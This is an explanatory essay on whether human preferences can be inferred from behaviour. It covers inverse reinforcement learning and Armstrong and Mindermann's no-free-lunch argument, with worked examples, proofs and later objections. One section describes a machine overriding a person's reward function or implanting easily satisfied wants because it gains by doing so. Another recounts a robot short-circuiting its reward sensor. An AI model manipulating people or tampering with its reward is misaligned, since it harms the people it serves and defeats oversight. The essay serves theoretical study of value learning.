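# Can preferences be separated from planning errors? The no-free-lunch argument and the research on reward identifiability

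## Inferring what people want from what they do

Reward identifiability is the question of how far an agent's behaviour determines what the agent wants. Economists face this question when they estimate workers' preferences from the jobs they take, and psychologists when they ask what motivates a mouse in a maze. In machine learning it belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function (a rule that puts numbers on what an agent wants) from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Like them, most later researchers assumed that the person being observed chooses well, or at worst errs at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argued that without it even a complete record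 of a person's behaviour puts no limit on what that person might want. Other researchers have since worked out which reward functions an observer can tell apart. Whether their results answer the 2017 argument or only state it more precisely depends on what each of them assumes.

### A walk home

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, and transition probabilities, which are how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It also has a reward function, which gives a number to each state, action or transition, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

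Suppose Ana leaves her office every evening and can either walk straight home, one step away, or go by the bakery, which leads only to her home. Once home, she stays there. Reaching the bakery is worth 2 to her, each step spent at home is worth 1, and the discount rate is 0.9. Walking straight home earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The bakery route earns 2 at once and then the same stream one step later, for a total of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Her optimal policy is to go by the bakery. The regret of a policy is how much less value it earns than the best policy, so walking straight home has a regret of 1.

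Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a known reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function from behavior. In the example, an observer who knows the streets watches Ana turn off to the bakery evening after evening and tries to recover the 2 and the 1 in her reward function.

### Why not copy the behaviour

Someone who only wanted to reproduce Ana's evenings could copy the policy without inferring a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers prefer the reward function when a machine must outperform the human, when it must work in new environments, and when people need to be able to interpret it. If the bakery moves, a helper who copied the rule "turn left at the office" will end up at an empty shop, but one who knows that Ana wants bread can look for the new address. Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient,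 2018) quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Sometimes researchers want to study the reward itself. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) gives the example of a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, but has only a record of their treatment decisions.

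Matching a human's performance requires much less than recovering their reward function. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver weighs one thing against another. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A good deal of ambiguity about the reward is therefore acceptable if the machine only has to drive as well as the driver it watched. The ambiguity starts to matter when the learned reward has to guide choices that the expert never made.

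### Ambiguity when the agent chooses perfectly

Some ambiguity remains even if the agent never errs. Russell had already remarked on it in 1998, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall. Two years later Ng and Russell described the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, for the case where reward depends only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, P for the transition matrix under the observed policy, and Pₐ for the matrix that results if the agent takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

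(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that the agent cannot gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. For Ana, this reduces to one inequality, that a visit to the bakery must be worth at least as much as a step at home. The pairs (2, 1), (200, 100) and (1, −50) all satisfy it.

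If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward function fits any behaviour. More generally, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy and handled with heuristics. Among the reward functions that fit, their method picks one that makes the observed action better than the next best by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards so that most states get a reward of zero. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for wide margins and few nonzero rewards comes from the designer, not from the agent's behaviour.

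Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which part of the ambiguity further observation could remove. They call the part it cannot remove representational unidentifiability. In their model, where the agent collects rewards forever, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change how the agent acts in any possible environment. They compare choosing between such reward functions to choosing between dollars and cents. They also include the all-zero reward, for a different reason: an indifferent agent may act in any way, so no series of experiments can rule indifference out. They therefore require the learner to get the reward right, up to a change of units, only when the agent is not indifferent, and accept any answer otherwise.

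They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, where two reward functions express different incentives but favour the same behaviour in the environment at hand. A change of environment can separate them. Suppose roadworks put an extra stretch of empty street, worth 0, between Ana's office and the bakery. The bakery route now earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9, so she walks straight home. Before the roadworks, an observer knew only that the bakery is worth at least one step at home. Now the observer also knows that it is worth at most about 2.1 steps. Other detours would tighten the range.

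Amin and Singh showed how an experimenter who can change the environment at will can infer an agent's rewards. The experimenter first pairs up many states at once and has the agent choose, for each pair, between staying in one state and moving to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. For every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Because each step is a binary search, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accepted error.

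They call such power over the environment unrealistic, and also tested a weaker experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. With a single maze, even the best of the many wall layouts they tried gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square, where the largest reward was 10. Repeated experiments are therefore useful, provided that the agent chooses optimally in every maze.

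### Potential shaping

Amin and Singh's tidy division also depends on letting reward attach to states alone. Once it can attach to transitions between states, a further ambiguity enters, which researchers had described earlier for quite another purpose. People who train reinforcement learning agents often add bonus rewards as hints, and the hints can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, has the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for contact with the ball and learns to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let Φ be any function that gives a number, a potential, to each state. Potential shaping adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the term

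F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The terms cancel in pairs along any path, because whatever the agent gains for entering a state it loses, after discounting, on leaving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, remains in the long run. Every policy's total shifts by that same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: apart from rescaling, any other reward added to transitions may change which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

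The theorem is reassuring for trainers, but for IRL it means there are more reward functions that optimal behaviour cannot separate. Their paper discussed setting the potential Φ of each state to that state's value under the best policy, a choice that *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) later takes up. For Ana that is 11 at the office and 10 at both the bakery and home. Going to the bakery now has a reward of 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 11 = 0, walking straight home has a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 11 = −1, and every later step has a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Under this reward function, Ana likes neither bread nor being at home, and only dislikes walking straight home from the office. Both reward functions produce the same behaviour, and would still do so if the streets were rearranged, because the theorem holds for any transition probabilities as long as the discount rate stays fixed.

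### When choices look noisy

Real people do not take the best option every time, so an IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the person turns rewards into choices. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then continuing to choose by the same rule, and β sets how sharply the person distinguishes better actions from worse ones. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. Ana's two routes have values 11 and 10, so she goes by the bakery on about 73% of evenings if β = 1 and about 95% if β = 3. Errors under this model are random, and the more value an error loses, the rarer it is. An observer who trusts the model and knows β learns more from Ana's occasional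 lapses than from perfect consistency, because the observer can work out from their frequency how much better the bakery route is. The observer can also rule out the all-zero reward, since under it she would take each route half the time.

The formula leaves open whether the lapses are mistakes. Economists have long used it under the name dynamic discrete choice, but they interpret it differently. They assume that the person always takes the best option, and that each option's appeal is shifted by a momentary shock that the person knows about and the observer cannot see. In the IRL version, the agent earns a small bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang proves that, with matching settings, the two models produce exactly the same choices, so no record of behaviour could be evidence for one over the other. On the economists' interpretation, Ana had a reason to go straight home on those 27%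 of evenings, perhaps the rain. IRL researchers who read the formula as noisy rationality would say that she made a mistake. The difference doesn't affect predictions of what she will do, but someone who wanted to help her would have to decide which interpretation was right.

### Learning values in order to act on them

The most demanding use of IRL, ambitious value learning, makes that decision unavoidable. AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah described it in the AI Alignment Forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). The aim is to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function (here much the same as a reward function) that captures what people care about well enough that an AI system could maximise it and leave people better off than they could have made themselves. Much IRL research aims only to imitate people, which at best matches human performance.

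Shah asked whether ambitious value learning makes sense even in principle, so he assumed unlimited computing power and data. The data could include how a person would act in any simulated situation, with false memories of how they got there. This set aside practical worries, such as a machine acting on its estimate too early. One reader objected that a person with a different past becomes a different person with different values, so the simulated lives would not yield a single utility function. Shah replied that this objection, if right, rules out every scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility, including ambitious value learning.

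Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already considered the same idealised setting in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay that Shah's series reprints. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computation and a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought this problem was wide open. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano concluded that such a model is "the main affair" in IRL.

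Ana's case has the same structure. Suppose she stops at the bakery on 73 evenings in 100. She may want the bread and sometimes forget it, or she may want to get home and be tempted in by the smell. Both explanations can fit every recorded evening, and recording more evenings would not help a machine choose between them. But a machine planning her evenings would send her to the bakery under the first explanation and steer her past it under the second.

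Christiano accepted that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He wrote that human decisions come from many interacting processes, and he expected that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as completely modelling their behaviour. A machine cannot learn the error model in the usual way either, because predicting a decision accurately does not separate the good part of it from the bad part. He thought cognitive science might one day supply the answer, but would more likely show that the question is badly posed.

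Choosing better data does not easily solve this problem. In a comment on Shah's essay, a reader suggested first learning how people say they want their lives to go, then inferring the rest of their values only from lives that go that way. Shah answered that this proposal also assumes an error model, in which people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go, though he thought it better than most such models. The reader replied that he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his own life to go, too.

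Christiano based his argument on what an error model has to do and did not prove a theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved one. They accept the two kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh described and add a third, which arises when agents choose badly and may remain even if we observe them in more environments.

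## The no-free-lunch argument of Armstrong and Mindermann

The two explanations of Ana's evenings attribute different preferences and different errors to her, but they predict the same behaviour. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), an early version of their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour by any person can be explained in such different ways. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. Those theorems show that no optimisation method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, so a method can do well only if it relies on assumptions about the problems it will be used on. For most learning problems, the mild assumption that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann argue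 that it is not enough for learning preferences.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. All the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias belong to the planner. The person follows the policy p(R), so a planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π when p(R) = π.

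As in Christiano's idealised setting, the observer already knows everything the person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and consider only policies that take the same action whenever the person returns to the same state. They admit that the restriction on policies is severe because it excludes anyone who learns from experience, but they adopt it for convenience and say that the results hold without it. For people who choose with some randomness, a pair is more or less compatible depending on how probable it makes the observed behaviour.

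Suppose someone could go to bed early but watches television every night. Television gives a reward of t tonight, and sleep gives a reward of b tomorrow, which a discount rate of 0.9 turns into 0.9b from tonight's point of view. Four different pairs explain this behaviour:

| Planner | Television (t) | Sleep (b) | Why the person watches | Better choice under this reward function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
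| Rational: takes the higher value | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 is more than 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Television, by 0.12 |
| Present-biased: multiplies all future value by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 is more than 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.243 | Sleep, by 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51 |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower value | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 is less than −0.18 | Sleep, by 0.12 |
| Indifferent: returns "television" for any reward function | 0 | 0 | The reward plays no part | Neither |

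A helper who believed the rational pair would leave the television on, while one who believed the present-biased pair would try to get the person to bed, because on that account each late night leaves them 0.51 worse off. Nobody would take the anti-rational or the indifferent pair seriously as an account of a human being, but both predict the person's evenings just as well.

Armstrong made a similar point with a very simple machine in an earlier essay, reprinted in Shah's series on value learning. The machine presses a left-hand button over and over. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the machine switches to a right-hand button, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. Even an observer who knows this whole program could interpret the machine in three ways. It might want to press the left button, in which case pressing X is like "coercive brain surgery". It might want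 to press the right button, in which case X frees it from an irksome obligation. Or it might be rational throughout, with X changing which button it enjoys.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The paper's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

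The theorem doesn't need a planner that ignores rewards. Any planner that returns π for the reward function R works, even if it responds sensibly to all other reward functions. To exclude such planners, an observer has to say which planners people could have, and behaviour alone doesn't determine that.

Behaviour restricts the planner a little, because it rules out planners that could not produce the observed policy under any reward function, such as one that always returns "sleep". It also restricts the combination of planner and reward. If the television watcher is rational, t must be at least 0.9b. If they have the present bias in the table, t need only be at least 0.27b. If they are anti-rational, t can be at most 0.9b. Together, the rational and anti-rational planners allow every pair of numbers, so an observer who cannot exclude either has learned nothing about t and b. Armstrong and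 Mindermann make the same point about earlier work that did infer biases and preferences together, noting that it considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational.

Changing the environment, as Amin and Singh did, also helps here to some extent. An experimenter could ask the television watcher tonight whether to lock the television for tomorrow evening. Tonight, both of tomorrow's options are in the future, so the present bias shrinks them equally. The present-biased person would accept the lock and the rational one would refuse it. But no experiment can separate the rational pair from the anti-rational one, because choosing the lowest total of the negated rewards is the same as choosing the highest total of the original ones, whatever the options are. For the same reason, the present-biased pair has an equivalent with negated rewards and a planner that reverses every choice, which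 would also accept the lock.

The problem can also be stated using Bayes' rule. To work out how probable a reward function is after seeing a policy, an observer has to know how probable the policy would be if the person had that reward function. A planner supplies this likelihood. Without a planner, the observer cannot apply the rule, however much data they have.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought" that the philosopher David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that facts about how things are never imply, by themselves, a conclusion about how they ought to be. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought", and an observer needs an assumption about how people's aims influence their actions to infer the second from the first. The comparison is loose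 in one respect, because Hume was writing about moral conclusions, while most people would regard Ana's liking for bread as a fact about Ana. But in both cases the observer has to supply the missing premise.

### What a wrong guess could cost

Failing to identify the reward function might do no harm if every candidate recommended roughly the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a second theorem, which follows an earlier result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). That paper studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If the robot knows nothing about how its signal can go wrong, it cannot rule out that the shower reward is real and the reward for something useful,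 such as baking cakes, is false. Everitt and colleagues proved that in this situation every policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst case of any other policy.

In the human case, the observed policy takes the place of the faulty signal, and the planner takes the place of whatever distorted it. Let M′ be the environment in which the machine will act on the person's behalf. Write V(R, π) for the total reward that policy π earns there under the reward function R, and V\*(R) for the most that any policy could earn. The worst-case regret of π is its largest possible shortfall over all reward functions:

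Reg(M′, π) = max over R of [V\*(R) − V(R, π)].

The theorem is that for every policy π,

Reg(M′, π) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(M′, π′).

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy's total reward under −R is the negative of its total under R, so when its regrets under the two are added, the totals cancel and the sum is V\*(R) + V\*(−R), which doesn't depend on the policy. Since V\*(−R) is the negative of the worst possible total under R, this sum is also the gap between the best and worst possible totals under R. For the R with the widest gap, the sum equals the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function. Every policy therefore has at least half of that largest regret under at least one of R and −R.

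In the television example, with t and b anywhere between −1 and 1, the widest gap is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, when one option is as good as possible and the other as bad as possible. A machine that always keeps the person up could leave them 1.9 worse off, and so could one that always sends them to bed. A machine that ignores the evidence and tosses a coin every evening leaves them at most 0.95 worse off on average, half as much, and this is the best guarantee available.

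The bound applies to value learning because, by the first theorem, every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour. Considering only compatible reward functions therefore excludes none of them and leaves the bound unchanged.

However, the bound doesn't depend on admitting every reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem about the share of attainable value that a policy loses, for any sufficiently varied set of candidate reward functions. Its simplest case has two states and two candidates, each rewarding a different state. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under either candidate.

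These results all describe the worst case. They do not imply that a machine would probably do badly, because they assign no probabilities to the reward functions, and a reward function under which someone hates both sleep and entertainment counts as much as any other. Everitt and colleagues called their own theorem unsurprising for a similar reason, since a signal that can go wrong in any way has no connection with the truth. They therefore chose to state explicitly how the signal and the truth are related. Their positive results assume, for example, that the designers can guarantee that some states are free of error and that only a limited number of the others are faulty.

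The bound was also the least original part of the paper. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier paper had nothing to do with inferring rewards, but this did not change the reviewer's view. The reviewer advised them to emphasize simplicity instead, as their main new contribution.

### Overriding a preference

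Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to say what it would mean for a machine to manipulate someone. They imagine a machine that can either leave a person alone or alter them so that they perfectly pursue a new reward function of the machine's choosing. The alteration could be as mild as advertising or as extreme as brain surgery. The person's complete policy includes what they would do in either case. One pair compatible with that policy describes a rational person who wants the old things if left alone and the new things if altered. Another describes a person whose wants never change, and whom the machine has forced to act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the machine overrides the person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour earns far less reward, by that function, than it could.

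This definition has no neutral starting point, so a machine that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. The definition also implies that a machine that maximises an imperfect person's reward gains by taking control. If the present-biased pair correctly describes the television watcher, replacing their planner with a rational one raises their reward by 0.51 an evening. The machine may gain by overriding even a perfectly rational person. It might give a small probability to implanted wants counting as real, and it can choose wants that are extremely easy to satisfy, so the expected gain may be large enough to justify implanting them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet include mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would appeal to here.

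### Why simple explanations do not help

No-free-lunch theorems rarely trouble people who build learning systems, because the world is more orderly than a random draw from all possible worlds, and a learner that prefers simple hypotheses can take advantage of this. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods of supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, do better than others if problems follow the Solomonoff prior. This prior gives a hypothesis roughly half as much weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. The advantage may be only slight. Armstrong writes that he at first thought the same idea might help with preferences. The anti-rational and the indifferent planner look contrived, so one might expect them to need longer descriptions.

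The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, because a language could have a one-letter command for anything, including a complete and accurate theory of human nature. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to remove this dependence by giving less weight to computers that are hard for other computers to emulate. He showed that the method fails for the set of all computers, and he suspected that every other method would fail too, although restricting the set might help in some cases. Any claim about which explanation is simplest therefore needs some condition on the language.

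Armstrong and Mindermann require only that a few basic operations take little code. These include running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function, turning a policy into a planner that always returns it, and turning a policy into a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. They call a language c-reasonable if the short combinations of these operations used in the proofs add at most c bits to a program.

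With these operations one can build three degenerate pairs out of any policy π:

- the indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does;
- the greedy planner and that same reward function with both signs reversed, so that the planner takes the action with the lowest reward and the reward function gives −1 for whatever π does.

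Under the first pair, the television watcher wants nothing. Under the greedy pair, they are perfectly rational in the short run and love exactly what they do. If that pair is reversed, they hate everything they do and do it because they hate it.

Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language each of these pairs is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. The proof is by comparison with π. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each degenerate pair consists of a program for π and a line or two of extra code, so it can't be much more complicated than π.

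Proposition 8 applies to any compatible pair, including the one we would regard as correct. If (p, R) is compatible, let −p be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p gives for its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the new pair is at most c bits more complex. So if the present-biased pair correctly describes the television watcher, there is an almost equally simple pair that assigns them a reward of −0.3 for television and −0.9 for a good night's sleep. A machine that adopted this pair and was trying to help would keep them up every night. A simplicity prior does little to prevent this. The error is also large, since the policy that is best for −R is the worst possible one for R.

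The force of the bound depends on the size of the constant c. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of one bit makes one explanation twice as probable as the other, and a difference of ten bits makes it about a thousand times as probable. If reversing the signs takes only a few bits, the reversed pair remains a plausible alternative to the true one. The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the bound also questioned the constant, which has to satisfy several conditions at once and might be large. Armstrong and Mindermann gave no upper limit for it in the version under review.

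### Other measures of simplicity

A short program can take a very long time to run, so a measure that also counts running time might expose the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair looks inefficient because its planner computes the reward of every available action before choosing one, and each computation runs the whole policy again. With a hundred possible actions, the policy runs a hundred times.

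Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither measure significantly penalizes the indifferent pair, because its planner ignores the reward function and takes about as long as the policy alone. The greedy pair also avoids a significant penalty if planners can read the reward function's code instead of only calling it. One can then write a planner that checks whether this code consists of a policy inside a standard wrapper. If it does, the planner extracts the policy and runs it once. Otherwise, it goes through the actions as usual. This planner always makes the same choices as the greedy planner, but on this reward function it is hardly slower than the policy. The same method works for the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the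 proof.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider remedies that others had suggested to them. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone doesn't help either, because the greedy planner can be written in a single line. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex does exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one can then divide the states into two groups, use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other, and so split the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion. They concede that the result may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but see no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler. They think most of these suggestions came from a wish to escape the theorem and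 had little to do with understanding planners and rewards.

In practice, the counterpart of Occam's razor is regularisation, which penalises a model for complexity as it learns. Shah, who introduced the reprint of Armstrong's essay, warned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation. He took the proof as a sign that regularisation would probably not be enough, a weaker conclusion than the one the theorems support for Kolmogorov complexity.

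### What remains a conjecture

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate planner–reward pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but the propositions do not rule out that a sensible pair is too. If one is, a simplicity prior would leave the observer undecided between them. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the prior would instead favour the degenerate pairs. Their Conjecture 9 states that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair for a human being is not close in complexity to the simplest compatible pair. They argue for this but do not prove it.

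Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair contains information that the behaviour does not. For example, the present-biased pair implies that the television watcher loses 0.51 every evening. For a whole human life, a sensible pair would determine the size of the mistake in every situation the person might face, including the effects of loss aversion, false beliefs, forgetfulness and a limited ability to plan. The degenerate pairs lack this detail. Someone with a reward of zero never makes a mistake, nor does someone whose reward is for doing whatever they do, and under the reversed pair every action is equally wrong. If the pattern of human error is intricate and hard to infer from behaviour, a program for the sensible pair has to be longer than one for a degenerate pair.

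The early version of the paper turned this into a theorem by means of a function B, which measures how much immediate reward the person gives up in each state:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over actions a of R(s, a).

For the indifferent and the greedy pair, B is 0 in every state, and for the reversed pair it is −1 in every state. For a sensible pair, B varies from state to state. Some of this variation isn't due to error, since anyone who gives up a little now for more later also has a negative B. Armstrong and Mindermann knew this and wanted B only as a sign of structure that the degenerate pairs lack. The theorem assumes that describing the policy together with B takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, where C is the draft's allowance for basic operations. Given this assumption, the sensible pair is more complicated than all three degenerate ones.

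The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption, which is close to the conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that a simple way of getting from the policy to B would undermine it. A NeurIPS reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified and thought the factor of 5 had been chosen to make the proof work, but expected the central claim to hold and later found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption convincing. Later critics have attacked the assumption in particular. The question is whether someone who already knew everything a person would do could give a short rule for telling which of those actions were mistakes.

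Summaries of the paper tend to lose the difference between its propositions and its conjecture. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Armstrong worked, reported that the paper shows that an AI which favours simpler hypotheses will come to favour incorrect models of the human, but this is Conjecture 9. In their abstract, Armstrong and Mindermann claim more cautiously that a reasonable simplicity prior cannot distinguish the true decomposition from others that lead to high regret. Proposition 8 is enough to support this claim if c is small, because the pair with both signs reversed is then about as simple as the true one and leads to the worst possible decisions. So even if the conjecture is false, an observer cannot tell from simplicity alone whether a person wants something or its opposite.

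Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was "no reason for despair" about inferring preferences. The assumption that people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, because it leaves out systematic bias, and the assumption that the simplest explanation is true is too weak. They saw plenty of room for assumptions between these two, and hoped that a few modest ones about the planner and the reward function would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They called such assumptions normative because observation cannot supply them. In an appendix, they used the example of a poker player to suggest that it might help to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as at the decision itself.

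## Objections to the argument, and what a normative assumption is

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo disputed Conjecture 9, the argument's unproven premise that a sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one. Other readers thought a little common sense would rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong himself came to think behaviour was the wrong place to look for preferences.

### Is the sensible pair more complex than the behaviour?

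Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the shortest program for the person's policy. But that program might consist of the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward function, a possibility he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.

Suppose we have a record of thousands of the television watcher's evenings, with different programmes and different mornings to follow, and of every offer to lock the television a day ahead. The shortest description of this record might be a rule for how much the person likes each programme, a rule for how much they value sleep, and a factor of 0.3 applied to everything in the future. The greedy pair, in which the person loves whatever they do, has to contain the whole record in some form. If the shortest form is those two rules and that factor, the greedy pair is the sensible pair plus some extra code, so someone who tried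 programs in order of length would reach the sensible pair first.

Kokotajlo claimed only that Armstrong and Mindermann had given no good reason to reject the hypothesis, which he did not himself believe. He argued that a sensible pair for a human being is surely complex, but so is human behaviour, and only the difference in complexity matters. The sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every program that produces the policy, since each produces it in one particular way. Nobody has found a simple algorithm that gets from behaviour to preferences, but this does not show that none exists, just as the lack of a complete physics does not show that there are no simple physical laws.

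Armstrong defended the point about information with a comparison to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two intricate images has to be larger than a file that unpacks into only the first, unless the second image follows easily from the first. Here the first image is the policy, and the second is a list of which actions are errors and how serious each one is. The sensible pair treats anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate) as an error, and paying more for better-tasting chocolate as a preference.

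Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already has the sensible planner and reward function as its parts, so anyone with that program can identify the errors with almost no extra information. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple route from the policy to the errors, but he took the fact that no one has found one as evidence against it. He also calculated that if n programs no longer than the sensible one all produce the policy, log₂ n bits of extra information are enough to pick out the sensible one, or about 20 bits for a million programs.

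Kokotajlo seems to be right about the logic. The early version's theorem assumes that the errors take a lot of extra code to describe. That assumption is false whenever the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, so nobody can use the theorem to refute the hypothesis. The remaining question is a judgement about human beings, and there Armstrong has the stronger case. One reader said he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads driving what they did. Kokotajlo partly agreed. He expected a mature theory of the mind to have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, and thought people would then have to argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on. So he also suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, though not because of the paper's argument.

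The reversed pair, (−p, −R), is a separate problem because it is almost as simple as (p, R) whether or not the conjecture holds. If a machine gives the true reward function R a probability of w and −R a probability of 1 − w, it values every outcome at 2w − 1 times its value under R. It therefore acts exactly as if it were certain of R when w is above one half, and of −R when w is below one half. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the true pair would be more probable than the reversed one, and any difference is enough for the machine to act on R. If the hypothesis is false, which pair is more probable may depend on accidents of the programming language.

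### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much, because it would imply that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the world by applying laws to initial conditions. But one can always write down absurd laws that produce the actual history from any initial conditions, and these need only slightly more code than the shortest program for that history. If the reasoning held, an AI scientist that relied on Occam's razor could not tell us whether anyone would have launched missiles if someone had posted the launch codes online. Kokotajlo doubted that many philosophers of science would accept this conclusion on such grounds.

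Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, in this world and in counterfactual ones. For humans, the equivalent is learning the policy, and he does not object to using Occam's razor for that. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task, but someone who wanted to know a person's preferences would still have to decide how to make that split.

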